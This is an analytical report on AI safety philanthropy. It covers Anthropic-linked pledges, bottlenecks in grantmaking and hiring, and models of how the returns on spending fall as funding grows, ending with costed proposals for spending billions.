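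Anthropic, as a company, has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic (2026) announced the first $20 million in February and described the group as a bipartisan 501(c)(4). This kind of US non-profit may lobby freely, but its donors get no tax deduction. The company has promised ten times as much for other purposes: $200 million for the research on workers, $150 million for a fellowship that places people early in their careers at non-profits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. Recipients of the first $500,000 of the Bay Area money included a food bank and a firefighters' toy programme.

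### How much of it AI safety is likely to get

Anthropic's $261 billion and the OpenAI Foundation's $220 billion add up to nearly half a trillion dollars, but the OpenAI Foundation and the Public Benefit Fund have main purposes other than AI safety. An estimate of what AI safety will get has to start with the remaining $187 billion, which comes from Anthropic's founders and staff and includes the company match.

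The founders can change their minds. Anthropic's share prospectus describes their pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and they have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give their fortunes away. David Callahan, editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little in the early years because they are busy, but he expects Anthropic's founders to follow through. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, mostly expects the same.

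The staff's promises look somewhat firmer, because Anthropic has reserved shares to match them. But if a longer-serving employee decides to keep one pledged share, charities also lose the three that Anthropic would have added. If the founders give three-quarters of what they have pledged and the staff give nine-tenths, the $187 billion falls to about $151 billion.

Hardly any of this money is available yet. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading. Most holders have to wait up to 180 days, until 17 May 2027 at the latest, to sell the rest, and many employees cannot give away most of their shares before the spring either. The founders may have to wait a year, although they can sell some shares after about six months. The company's 2027 results could bring both dates forward.

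The number of shares stays the same during the wait, but their value can rise or fall with the market. The founders' pledge was worth about $150 billion at the opening price on 19 November and $118 billion two trading days later. Selling could also push the price down, since all the shares promised to charity total about three times the number that Anthropic sold in its record offering.

Nobody knows what Anthropic's shares will be worth when the restrictions end. Analysts' early figures range from Morningstar's $92 to a two-year target of $155 from Melius Research, both above the price on 23 November. But investors were paying the equivalent of $5.61 a share as recently as March 2025. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 and has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. A return to February's price would reduce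 the promised money by 70 per cent. A fall of one-third, which would not be unusual for a young technology company's shares in a single year, would reduce the $151 billion to about $100 billion.

Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, told Transformer that even in a crash, charities would not have to return gifts of shares that employees had earned legitimately, whereas many recipients of FTX money had to give it back after FTX collapsed.

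Finally, much of the money will go to other causes. People close to Anthropic have long-standing ties to global health charities. Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell. GiveDirectly, which gives cash to people in poverty, has spent months preparing to grow, and the Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, also expects more support for its field. At least one founder plans to give to a US government scheme of savings accounts for children. Employees also give to political campaigns, although the $401,250 that Transformer traced to four candidates is small by comparison. TechCrunch's interviews, as UA.News summarises them, suggest that the money will mostly go to AI safety research and to groups linked to effective altruism, but some of those groups work on other problems, such as preventing malaria and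 improving the welfare of chickens.

AI safety would get $20 billion if a fifth of the remaining $100 billion went to it, and $50 billion if half did. The assumed share therefore matters more than any other assumption, and it has the least evidence behind it, because most of these donors have not yet chosen which causes to fund.

### Estimates of the total for AI safety

Estimates of the total vary widely. In spring 2026, one writer estimated the wealth available for AI safety at almost $100 billion, most of it from Anthropic. The writer mentioned that another reasonable person thought it was about $40 billion, and that the two had not debated the difference.

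A more detailed estimate, from after Anthropic's funding round in May, takes the company's owners group by group:

- Founders own about 10 per cent of the company, and 17 per cent of that will go to good AI safety work.
- Staff own about 25 per cent, and 14 per cent of that will go to good AI safety work.
- Investors own about 65 per cent. AI safety donors hold a twentieth of that, and will spend 70 per cent of their part well.

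Multiplying these out gives 1.7 per cent of Anthropic from the founders, 3.5 per cent from staff and 2.3 per cent from investors, a total of 7.5 per cent, which the estimate rounds down to 7. That 7 per cent was worth $68 billion at May's valuation and would be worth $105 billion at $1.5 trillion. The author made clear that the inputs were quick guesses. The estimate includes only money that the author expects donors to spend well, not all donations.

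Later disclosures suggest that the staff figure is too high. The estimate assumed that employees had pledged 65 per cent of their shares, or about 16 per cent of the company, but the staff pledges and the company match together come to about 790 million shares, less than 5 per cent of the company. If a little over a fifth of the pledged stock goes to good AI safety work, as the estimate assumes, staff contribute about 1 per cent of the company instead of 3.5, and the total falls to about 5 per cent, or $75 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The true figure could be higher if employees also give shares that the company does not match.

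Nearly half of that $75 billion comes from early investors, whose plans are the hardest to check. Their 2.3 per cent is worth about $34 billion at the same valuation, or $23 billion if the share price falls by a third. Adding $23 billion to the $20 billion from founders and staff gives about $43 billion, close to the lower of the two spring estimates. More cautious assumptions about share prices and broken promises can explain most of the gap between $40 billion and $100 billion, so the gap need not reflect any deep disagreement about AI safety.

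At the 2026 rate of $1.8 billion a year, even the smallest of these sums, $20 billion, would last 11 years, and $100 billion would last about 55. But if spending keeps growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, and the new money has to pay for all of it from 2027, $20 billion would run out in 2030 and $100 billion in 2033, assuming no investment returns.

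## What limits how fast the money can be spent

In August 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than it committed in all of 2025, but it says a shortage of staff time is still the main thing preventing it from doing more (Coefficient Giving, 2026, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*). A large funder can give money away quickly if a few of its grants are very big, but it takes longer if each grant is small, new or hard to judge. The organisation that receives a grant then has to find people to do the work, and most of them need a supervisor.

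### At the funder

Grantmakers often start work on a grant before anyone has applied. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* describes grantmakers looking for founders at conferences, reading new papers to find promising authors, and publishing requests for proposals, one of which can bring in 500 projects. The grantmaker then has to judge whether an idea would matter if it worked and whether the applicants could carry it out. Calculations help only a little with this, so much of the work is talking to independent experts and the applicants' former colleagues. The grantmaker then writes a case for whoever approves the grant, decides on any conditions, and keeps in touch with the recipient, sometimes once a year and sometimes every other week.

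*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the public evidence on hiring, cites a quick estimate by Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, that only 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers. Hazell had little confidence in the number. If donors give $1.8 billion in 2026, each grantmaker would be responsible for an average of $30 million to $60 million on that estimate. According to Jake Mendel's *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025), Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had three grant investigators in late 2025 and expected to make over $140 million in grants that year, up from $40 million in 2024. That is about $47 million per investigator, which is already within that range. Other grantmakers handle less. Coefficient Giving tells job applicants that its AI and biosecurity grantmakers handle an average of more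 than $10 million a year.

Hazell, who worked on AI governance, regularly saw his colleagues turn down proposals that plausibly met the funding standard, or leave them waiting, because nobody had time to assess them. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year. He writes that if the funder hires one person fewer, that money usually stays in an account for another year.

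Both men were trying to persuade people to become grantmakers. 80,000 Hours, which says the field needs dozens more grantmakers, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. The shortage may not be as bad as they think.

The blogger Scott Alexander had doubts, and replied to Muehlhauser that he could name five organisations able to absorb an extra $10 million, including METR and Apollo, which test AI models for dangerous abilities. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people, sometimes including Alexander, for a month or two, and they move millions of dollars to groups like these. Alexander asked why Coefficient Giving can't do the same if it is easy, and whether the Fund should be doing it at all if it is hard.

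Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money. It may want other funders so that it doesn't depend on one. Its further plans may be worthwhile but fall below the bar set by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder. It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, when no one had time to look again, or it may be in the queue for a grant. In the last two cases, an outside donor can fund good work months before Coefficient Giving does. If the plans fall below the bar, the donor is funding something that Coefficient Giving considers a worse use of money than its other options. An outsider reading the organisation's funding appeal usually can't tell which reason applies.

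Marcus Abramovitch made a different objection in the same discussion. He guessed that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety in May 2026 and about 50 worked full-time on funding them, or 28 workers per grantmaker. If an average organisation has ten people, each grantmaker has about three organisations to look after, many of which need only a renewal. Some of the 1,400 also work for companies or governments and don't need grants. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that much of the job is bringing in people who don't work on AI safety yet.

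Abramovitch's calculation suggests that the current grantmakers could keep funding the current organisations. It is much less informative about starting new ones, which takes far more staff time per dollar. Muehlhauser's team wants to decide what the field lacks, find someone to found an organisation to supply it, and help that person start. It closed an open call for proposals to free up time for this, and *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* advertised for recruiters to help with the search.

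The case for many more grantmakers therefore depends on how well this kind of search works. Aaron Scher, another commenter, thought that AI safety had lots of money and few strong applicants, and said he had seen no evidence to justify confidence that grantmakers could create the missing projects. The public evidence is mostly success stories that funders have chosen to tell. In one, a researcher named Jason Gross asked Mendel for $10,000 of computing time. Their conversations led to a $1 million grant and then to Theorem, a start-up that develops ways to prove that software does what it should. Theorem later raised money at one of the highest valuations in its start-up programme. That is impressive, but the valuation does not measure Theorem's effect on the risk of catastrophe.

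80,000 Hours describes two researchers who were leaving a major AI company to start an organisation. Both had other job offers, and a Coefficient Giving grantmaker thinks they would probably have taken them if the funding decision had been slower. This is better evidence that delay matters, although 80,000 Hours does not report what the organisation has achieved.

Funders may be unable to hire grantmakers quickly even when many people apply. Over 1,500 people applied for Coefficient Giving's 2026 vacancies, according to a rejection email that one of them posted. The funder had extended the deadline because it had too few applications, and several applicants and onlookers were annoyed. Muehlhauser replied that recent graduates have done well as grantmakers, but the team can take on only so many before it needs more managers. Hazell, in *What's the case for hiring more grantmakers rather than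 lowering the rigorousness bar?*, adds that funders are cautious about giving a newcomer influence over large sums. A bad grant is harder to catch in time than bad research, which an employer can review before it goes out.

Technical grantmakers are also hard to hire, because Mendel's team wants people who could succeed as researchers, and most of them would rather do research. When he got his own offer, the team had nobody else left to make an offer to. He worries that lowering the hiring bar much would do long-term harm, but concedes that the team may be making the wrong trade-off. A critic commenting on Mendel's post thought that what grantmakers knew mattered more than how many there were. The critic argued that few of the funder's staff understood the hardest technical problems of alignment well enough to recognise good work on them, and that many of the people who did would not leave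 their research but would happily make grants on the side.

In 2026 Coefficient Giving got round some of these problems by changing its procedures. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. The funder took 12 days from its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million for him to set up an institute. Grants have also become much larger: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation; more than $70 million over two years for the research group Redwood; and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. These three come to about $298 million, equal to 85 per cent of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025.

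Staff time now limits how many grants funders can make far more than how much money they can give. Muehlhauser's claim that a missing grantmaker leaves $30 million idle was reasonable in May, but by the end of August his employer had shown that it could move very large sums with its existing staff. A missing grantmaker now mainly means that nobody looks into some small or unfamiliar projects, and Redwood's $70 million does little for an unknown founder who needs $200,000.

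### At the organisation

A large grant can also sit unspent with its recipient. Knowing how many people there are to pay helps us estimate how much might be unspent.

Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, 600 of them in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy and advocacy. His estimate for 2022 was 400. That implies growth of 40 per cent a year, though part of the increase comes from including more organisations in the later estimate. The curves he fitted to the data show slower growth, of 21 per cent a year for technical staff and about 30 per cent for the rest. But they assume that each organisation has always had its present number of staff, which overstates past staff numbers and so understates growth.

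McAleese's figures are guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. They include staff at AI companies and at government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. One reader noticed that he kept revising his figures for past years upwards, and suggested that the true number for 2025 might be one and a half to two times his estimate.

The $1.8 billion that donors may give in 2026 is about $1.3 million for each of Abramovitch's 1,400 workers. If there are really twice as many workers, it is still about $640,000 each, and donors do not pay for those at companies and government bodies. Epoch's new grant of $68 million over three years gives a rough idea of what a worker costs. McAleese counted about 25 people at Epoch in 2025, and it plans to roughly triple its capacity. If that means 75 people, the grant is about $300,000 per person per year, covering salaries and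 all other costs.

So most of the money given in 2026 can't be paying for the people who work in the field this year. Some of it buys computing time, stipends for trainees and political campaigns, which the headcount doesn't include. Some grants also cover two or three years, so the recipients will hold part of the money until 2027 or 2028. That is ordinary budgeting if they can hire as planned, but if they can't, the money will sit unspent in their accounts instead of the funder's.

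Organisations struggle to hire as planned, largely because they lack people who can supervise others. In late 2025, MATS Research, a non-profit that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from non-profits, think tanks, AI companies, other safety businesses, funding organisations and government. They said a senior researcher can guide only a limited number of juniors before the quality of the work drops, even if there is money to hire more. Employers therefore look for people who need hardly any supervision. They rely most on having worked with a candidate themselves, or on the word of a trusted colleague who has, because a bad hire uses up scarce supervision.

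AI coding tools may be making this worse. Interviewees said that experienced engineers noticed and corrected bad code written by AI, while juniors often accepted it and someone later had to rewrite it. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, so programmes that train large numbers of beginners could be preparing them for jobs that will soon be scarce.

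John Teichman interviewed all 23 people himself and wrote up his impressions without recording how many held each view. He spoke to fewer people in policy than in technical research. Still, MATS trains mostly junior researchers, so it had no obvious reason to find a shortage of senior ones.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found a similar pattern in other jobs. Without a good head of operations, an organisation may be unable to take on researchers whose salaries it can already afford. Candidates for such posts tend to be either experienced managers with little commitment to AI safety or committed people with little experience. Hiring is also harder for policy organisations because their staff usually need to live in Washington or Brussels, and some government posts require a particular citizenship or a security clearance.

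The training on offer does not match these needs well. A count from April 2026 found about 20 research fellowships, which expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people during the year, and about seven fellowships for all other roles, with around 300 places. Organisations consulted for the count said that a research vacancy attracted dozens of qualified applicants. Other vacancies often drew hundreds of applications, of which five or fewer met the basic requirements. Kairos, a non-profit that runs training programmes, argued that month that the biggest gap was now in generalists, people who can run projects and organisations, and it was launching a programme to train them.

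The evidence for all this is thin. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that most of it comes from a few prolific sources, especially MATS and Coefficient Giving's own grantmakers. Its author had been in the field for only four months. The most comprehensive public study of policy hiring she found dates from 2023, and she found no solid data on whether there are too few founders, so claims about the size of either shortage rest mostly on anecdotes. The shortage of supervisors is the best supported, because several kinds of employers described it.

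### What money can buy, and how soon

Even if AI safety is talent-constrained, more money can help, because it can be used to train people or persuade them to change jobs. How much this helps depends a good deal on how long it takes.

Kairos is a good test because Coefficient Giving gave it $50 million for two years and it has tried to grow very fast. It grew from three staff in January 2026 to 12 when it announced the grant, and wanted 18 by the end of the year. Its largest programme, SPAR, pairs beginners with mentors for research projects. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500. Many of the extra applications were weak, but the number of strong ones also rose.

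Kairos used to think its most promising participants needed one to three years before they did useful work, but it now estimates five to nine months. If that is right, money spent on training can produce results within a year. But Kairos is judging its own programmes, and the estimate applies only to the best participants, perhaps the top tenth in SPAR's case, or about 50 people a round. Kairos also thinks the main reason for the change is that people feel more urgency about AI, which donors cannot buy, so they leave university or a well-paid job sooner. Kairos has identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes. It believes it was the main cause in a large fraction of these cases, though it admits this is hard to establish.

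Higher salaries can fill jobs faster than training can. Kairos offers generalists $105,000 to $145,000, or up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area, where it offers senior staff up to $270,000. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to consider paying more to compete for the best people. It has also set up Project Tailwind to find founders for ambitious new organisations, and it thinks many people now working at leading AI companies could do more good by founding one.

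If better pay draws an experienced manager out of an unrelated business, AI safety gains a manager within months. If it moves a senior researcher from one AI safety organisation to another, the old employer is left with the vacancy, and both organisations may now have to pay more. Hiring a researcher from an AI company's safety team falls somewhere in between, because the gain depends on what that person was doing there and whether the company finds an equally good replacement.

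Training supervisors takes years. Suppose a field has 100 supervisors, each looking after four juniors. Juniors need four years of experience before they can supervise anyone, and a quarter of them turn out to be good at it. Each year, 100 of the 400 juniors reach four years of experience and 25 of those become supervisors. The number of supervisors therefore grows by 25 per cent a year, close to the growth rates McAleese found for staff, and triples in five years.

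Donors could pay for research managers, who help researchers plan and finish their projects, so that each supervisor could take six juniors instead of four. Research managers are hard to find, but they do not need to be outstanding researchers, so employers can choose from a larger group of people. The extra juniors would benefit the field at once, but they would not add to the number of supervisors for another four years. Recruiting experienced scientists from universities and companies would be quicker. Tsimerman's institute, for example, is meant to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

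The number of grantmakers can grow faster than the number of supervisors because there are so few grantmakers to begin with. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled in about the same time without, in its own view, making worse grants. If Longview's six new grantmakers each direct $30 million a year, that adds up to $180 million. The talent review guesses that growing any faster might harm quality, although none of the funders has said so. A funder can also hire part-time recommenders, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does. They are probably good enough at deciding whether a well-known organisation should get more money, but less suited to finding someone to found a new one.

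Within a year, money can pay for computing time, bigger grants to proven teams, training for people who are nearly ready to work in the field, and some new grantmakers. Within about five years, it can also help produce many more supervisors, heads of operations and mature organisations, if donors start paying for them now and keep paying.

More money would do little to ease other limits. A researcher who lacks the citizenship required for a government post can't take the post at any salary. Policy staff need to know how legislatures and agencies really work, and the people MATS interviewed thought staff could learn this only by working in or alongside government. Interviewees also thought the most elusive skill in technical work was "research taste", the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing. Fellowships can give people practice at it, but three months is often too short even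 to find out who can work independently. Hiring more people on each side also won't settle the field's disagreement about which work reduces the risk of catastrophe.

### Money that waits and money that is wasted

A funder that waits to spend its money loses time, which matters a great deal if powerful AI arrives within a few years, but it can still decide later how to put the money to good use. A funder wastes money when it pays for work that achieves nothing or that could have been done just as well for less. Anxiety about waiting may lead a funder to waste more. Coefficient Giving says it puts results ahead of spending and expects to keep refusing many proposals, including good ones. But it has also shortened its investigations, and Hazell's impression is that funders now demand less rigour than they did a year ago.

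Failed organisations are one place to look for waste. Of the 70 organisations and research groups on McAleese's technical list, only three have a closing date, all in 2024. One of the three is MIRI, which also appears on his other list as an advocacy group. A failure rate this low would be surprising in a field where most organisations are only a few years old. Funders may have chosen extremely well, or they may have kept weak organisations going. The list probably also understates failures, because an organisation that closed in 2022 and took down its website would have been easy to miss.

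The talent review's rough guess is that people start at most a few dozen AI safety organisations each year, and that perhaps only a few make a real difference. Even if that is right, the money given to the others was not necessarily wasted. Like an investor in start-ups, a grantmaker who backs ten new organisations without knowing which will succeed may do very well if one turns out to be excellent. But this depends on how often funders find an excellent organisation, which their anecdotes don't show. A grant can also do harm. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post thought that Coefficient Giving's early grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight.

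The biggest recent grants are very large compared with the organisations that received them. Kairos has about $25 million a year to spend. Even if it paid each of its 18 planned staff $270,000, salaries would come to less than $5 million. The remaining $20 million would have to go on workshops, student groups, support for trainees, new projects and other costs, or stay in the bank. Kairos has plans for all of these, and says it is giving a large initial budget to a team that will take on short-lived opportunities as they come up. That budget could be very useful, but a young organisation might also spend it badly.

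Redwood has more than $35 million a year. At Epoch's $300,000 per person, that would pay for over 110 people. McAleese counted about ten at Redwood in 2025, though his count may well be too low. Redwood may also need a lot of computing time, and Coefficient Giving has encouraged its recipients to ask for larger computing budgets. By late 2027, roughly halfway through each two-year grant period, donors should be able to see how many people Redwood and Kairos have hired and how much of the money is unspent.

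## How quickly returns fall as spending grows

Even if Redwood and Kairos spend their new grants on time, the last million dollars will probably do less good than the first. How much less matters to donors. AI safety could use $10 billion a year and still do more good per dollar than most other causes if returns fall slowly, but if they fall fast, part of this year's $1.8 billion might already do more good elsewhere.

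### A formula for falling returns

In the simplest model, the good a field does grows with the logarithm of its spending, so a field that spends x dollars a year produces a total value of k ln(x), where k is a constant that sets the units. The value of the next dollar is the slope of that curve, k/x, which halves when spending doubles. Each doubling adds the same amount of good, so going from $1 billion to $2 billion a year achieves as much as going from $2 billion to $4 billion, although the second step costs twice as much.

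Cotton-Barratt, who gave to MIRI in 2016, argues that research fields tend to behave roughly like this because they contain many separate problems whose costs vary enormously, and people generally solve the cheap ones first. One of his examples, which comes up in the comments on *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, has 100 equally valuable problems, each costing 5 per cent more than the one before. If the first costs $1, the first 50 cost $209 in total. Doubling that budget solves 63 problems and doubling it again solves 77, so each doubling adds 13 or 14.

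Some evidence supports this pattern. The US has approved new drugs at a fairly steady pace while the resources going into them grew exponentially, as the model predicts, though opportunities running out may not be the only reason. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher reported a similar pattern in 1978 for first-rate scientific discoveries. Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* extends the model to lobbying for a range of related policies, which is closer to what many AI safety organisations do. He treats the model as an approximation and expects returns to be higher than it predicts at the start of a field's life and lower near the end.

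A more general version makes the value of the next dollar proportional to x^(−e), where x is spending and e is a number to estimate (not the 2.718 of natural logarithms). When spending rises by 1 per cent, the value of the next dollar falls by about e per cent. Returns never fall if e is 0, and they follow the logarithmic model if e is 1.

Open Philanthropy has used this general form to divide money between causes. In 2021 it put e at 0.375 for GiveWell's grants, though it has also said it thinks of grantmaking as logarithmic by default. Cotton-Barratt mentions a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found logarithmic returns in mature sciences but square-root returns in young ones, which corresponds to an e of 0.5. That finding is mildly encouraging for AI safety, which is a young field. But the study counted first-rate contributors, and nobody knows how well their number tracks progress.

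The table sets the value of the next dollar at 1 when the field spends $1 billion a year.

| e | Where the figure comes from | At $2B a year | At $10B | At $30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | Open Philanthropy's estimate for GiveWell | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | Young sciences | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 1 | Logarithmic model | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 1.5 | Illustration of a steeper fall | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.006 |

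At $2 billion, the best and worst rows differ by a factor of about two, which is small compared with the other uncertainties about a donation. At $30 billion, they differ by a factor of more than 40. Someone giving this year can therefore manage without knowing e, but someone planning how to use Anthropic's pledges needs to know it.

Grantmakers could estimate e by asking how much more money they could place if they halved their funding bar. *Pareto distributed opportunities* shows why. Suppose the amount of money that could go to projects better than some level q is proportional to q^(−a), a power law with a few superb projects and very many poor ones. If a funder pays for the best projects first, the quality of the last project funded after spending x dollars is proportional to x^(−1/a), so e equals 1/a. If halving the bar doubles the amount grantmakers could place, e is 1. If it increases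 that amount more than sixfold, e is 0.375, and if it increases it by only about 60 per cent, e is 1.5.

Cotton-Barratt, replying to the post, suggested that there could be "lots and lots of opportunities to fund mediocre research", especially if a funder advertises for it. In that case returns would fall slowly once they were low, but a donor's next dollar would still do little good.

The formula also doesn't specify whether x is a year's spending or all the money spent so far. The problems Cotton-Barratt describes stay solved, which suggests using the total. Suppose a field has already spent $3 billion and now spends $1 billion a year. Doubling this year's budget would bring the total to $5 billion instead of $4 billion, so the next dollar would be worth only a fifth less. If the field kept the higher budget for ten years, the total would be $23 billion instead of $13 billion, and the next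 dollar would be worth 43 per cent less. Using yearly spending, as the estimates for AI safety do, assumes that new problems appear about as fast as people solve old ones. That may be reasonable while companies keep releasing more capable models.

### An estimate for AI safety

The writer who put the wealth available for AI safety at almost $100 billion in spring 2026 also estimated that the field was spending about $1 billion a year. In the writer's view, the remaining opportunities were still good, but several times worse than the average of what donors already funded. Doubling the spending would probably roughly halve the value of the next dollar again.

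If the next dollar does half as much good each time annual spending doubles, e is 1. On this estimate, the next dollar does half as much good at $2 billion a year as at $1 billion, a tenth as much at $10 billion, and a thirtieth as much at $30 billion.

The claim that remaining opportunities are several times worse than average also fits logarithmic returns. If returns have been logarithmic since 2017, when the field spent about $9 million, the average dollar added as spending grew to $1 billion did nearly five times as much good as the last dollar. But the writer offered no data for either claim, and both could come from the same hunch about how the field works.

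The $1 billion starting point was also going out of date. Manifund's rough figures imply that donors will give about $1.8 billion in 2026. If organisations spent at that rate, the next dollar would already be worth about 56 per cent of its value at $1 billion, and most of the imagined doubling would have happened. If spending then grew to $10 billion, the next dollar would be worth 18 per cent of its value at $1.8 billion.

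The writer gave two reasons for the decline in returns. As a field grows, it hires weaker people and funds weaker organisations. It also moves on to less important projects, which would happen even if everyone were equally skilled. The first 100 people in a field take on its most important problems, so 100 people who join a field of 900 have to pick from what is left.

The two causes call for different remedies. A funder can counter the first by recruiting better people, perhaps at higher pay. The second applies only if important problems are running out, and they may not be. In May, Muehlhauser wrote that dozens of projects still needed someone to start them, including a credible scorecard of AI companies, more specialised outside auditors, and technology for checking that parties keep to agreements about AI. If he is right, the shortage is mostly of people who could run such projects. One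 forum commenter doubted that a field this young has easy problems to use up, since researchers don't yet agree on its basic concepts. On that view, early spending may have been worth less than the model assumes, because some of it went on finding out what the problems were.

The writer concluded from these estimates that there was about 30 times more money than AI safety organisations could spend. That number depends heavily on investment returns. The writer assumed that $2 billion invested today would fund spending of $1 billion a year for eight years. That would require returns of about 50 per cent a year if the payments fell at the end of each year, and about 100 per cent if they fell at the start. With no growth, spending $2 billion a year for eight years would cost $16 billion, and $100 billion would cover that about six times.

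Donors have a case for giving elsewhere once AI safety's next dollar would do less good than a dollar given to the best alternative, even if the field could still spend it. Suppose each doubling of annual spending halves the good done by the next dollar. If the best alternative does a tenth as much good per dollar as AI safety does at $1 billion a year, the field has room for $10 billion a year. If the alternative does half as much good, the field has room for $2 billion.

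### Coefficient Giving's growth from $40 million to $140 million

The best-known evidence that returns fall slowly comes from Coefficient Giving's technical safety team, which made $40 million of grants in 2024 and expected to make over $140 million in 2025. According to *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, the team believes that the distribution of impact per dollar was about the same in both years, so that it funded roughly three times as much work both at the top of the range and near the funding bar.

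This could still be consistent with an e of 1, because the team shares its opportunities with every other funder, so x has to be the spending of the whole field. If x were the team's own budget, the next dollar should have lost about 70 per cent of its value. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropy for reducing climate risk, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times what donors gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. Even with logarithmic returns, an extra $100 million would lower the value of the next dollar by only 12 to 18 per cent. A fall of that size would be very hard to detect from grantmakers' judgements about unfinished work, though the fall could be larger within technical research, which is only part of the field.

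The spread may also have stayed the same simply because the funder kept its bar fixed and hired more people to look for grants. A larger team would find more grants above that bar, of much the same quality as before. This would suggest that the smaller team had been missing good grants, but it wouldn't show what happens when a funder has more money and must lower its bar to spend it.

That seems to be roughly what happened. One of Mendel's colleagues commented on his post that without him the team would have made fewer and worse grants in theory and in interpretability, which is the study of what goes on inside AI models. The colleague expected to find other neglected areas of similar size. Each new grantmaker can open up an area where the best projects are still unfunded, so a funder's overall returns may fall slowly even if they fall quickly within each area. Malaria funders do something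 similar when they expand into a second region instead of spending more in the first.

2024 was also an unusually low starting point. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to act on the view that better AI had made technical safety research more valuable, and that it was catching up in 2025. Presumably good proposals had accumulated, or nobody had asked the people who would have written them, and a funder can clear that kind of backlog only once.

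The field was also growing, with more researchers and more capable models to study, so any given budget would probably have done more good in 2025 than in 2024. To separate this from the effect of extra money, someone would need to compare what the team would have funded in a single year with $40 million and with $140 million.

Before the expansion, the team had found it hard to identify what it was missing. Peter Favaloro, who set up the new technical grantmaking team, was "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" grants he and his colleagues found. This may be because the best projects need grantmakers' help to take shape, as Mendel says he spends most of his time drawing out better proposals rather than judging those that arrive. If so, counting only the proposals grantmakers already have will make returns seem to fall faster than they do.

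This evidence is weaker still because the funder judged itself. The team that had tripled in size decided that quality had held up, and Mendel published the result in November 2025 in a post meant to attract applicants. Most of the research the team had funded that year could hardly have produced results by then. A more convincing test would be to have outside researchers rank the finished work from a sample of both years' grants, with the dates removed.

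The episode is decent evidence that technical AI safety could use much more than $40 million from its largest funder, but weak evidence about how quickly returns fall beyond $2 billion. Coefficient Giving's wider spending on technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and is expected to reach $1 billion or more in 2026. Coefficient Giving offers these totals as a rough sign of how many exciting opportunities it finds. They are a weaker sign than they used to be, because it now has other reasons to spend quickly. It thinks powerful AI may arrive soon, and it wants organisations to be larger before other donors' money comes in. Both reasons could justify funding less promising work now. However, Coefficient Giving (2026) told job applicants in the spring that the work it was not getting to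 was critically important.

Returns also depend on who is giving. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving claimed that it could usually point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar from Good Ventures, partly because some groups need money from other sources. If e is 1, that advantage offsets two- to fivefold growth in the field's spending. Coefficient Giving was looking for new donors at the time, so it had a reason to be optimistic, and many of those grants may since have been funded.

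### Proposals for spending billions

A few people have tried to work out what AI safety would do with far more money. The most concrete attempt is a list of ideas, several of them with prices. Its author meant it as a floor, for use once donors had paid for everything better, and thought there were much better uses for money at the time of writing. The author also warned that some of the ideas might be bad.

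| Proposal | How the author got the sum | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Leading researchers from AI companies | 50 people × $100M | $5B a year |
| More junior researchers | 200 people × $10M | $2B a year |
| Campaigns to raise public awareness | Guess at a sensible ceiling | $500M a year |
| Computing power for safety research | Rough guess | $100M a year |
| Masks for everyone in the US | 350M people × 3 masks × $3 | $3.15B once |
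| US residence permits for foreign researchers | 100 people × $1M | $100M once |

The yearly items total $7.6 billion, of which the two salary items make up $7 billion. The other items would use $600 million a year, about a third of what donors are already likely to give in 2026. Any claim that AI safety has ready uses for many billions a year therefore depends on hiring people at the salaries AI companies pay, or on ideas whose cost nobody has managed to estimate.

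#### Hiring at AI companies' prices

The multiplication is correct, but the author offered the $7 billion as what donors could spend in an extremely optimistic world. The $100 million salary comes from offers Meta made to researchers at rival companies. The author suspects that Meta didn't recruit many of the best people, who are often loyal to their employers and already rich. If only ten of the 50 accepted, the first line would fall to $1 billion. If the $100 million were spread over four years, each person would cost $25 million a year, and the line for all 50 would fall to $1.25 billion.

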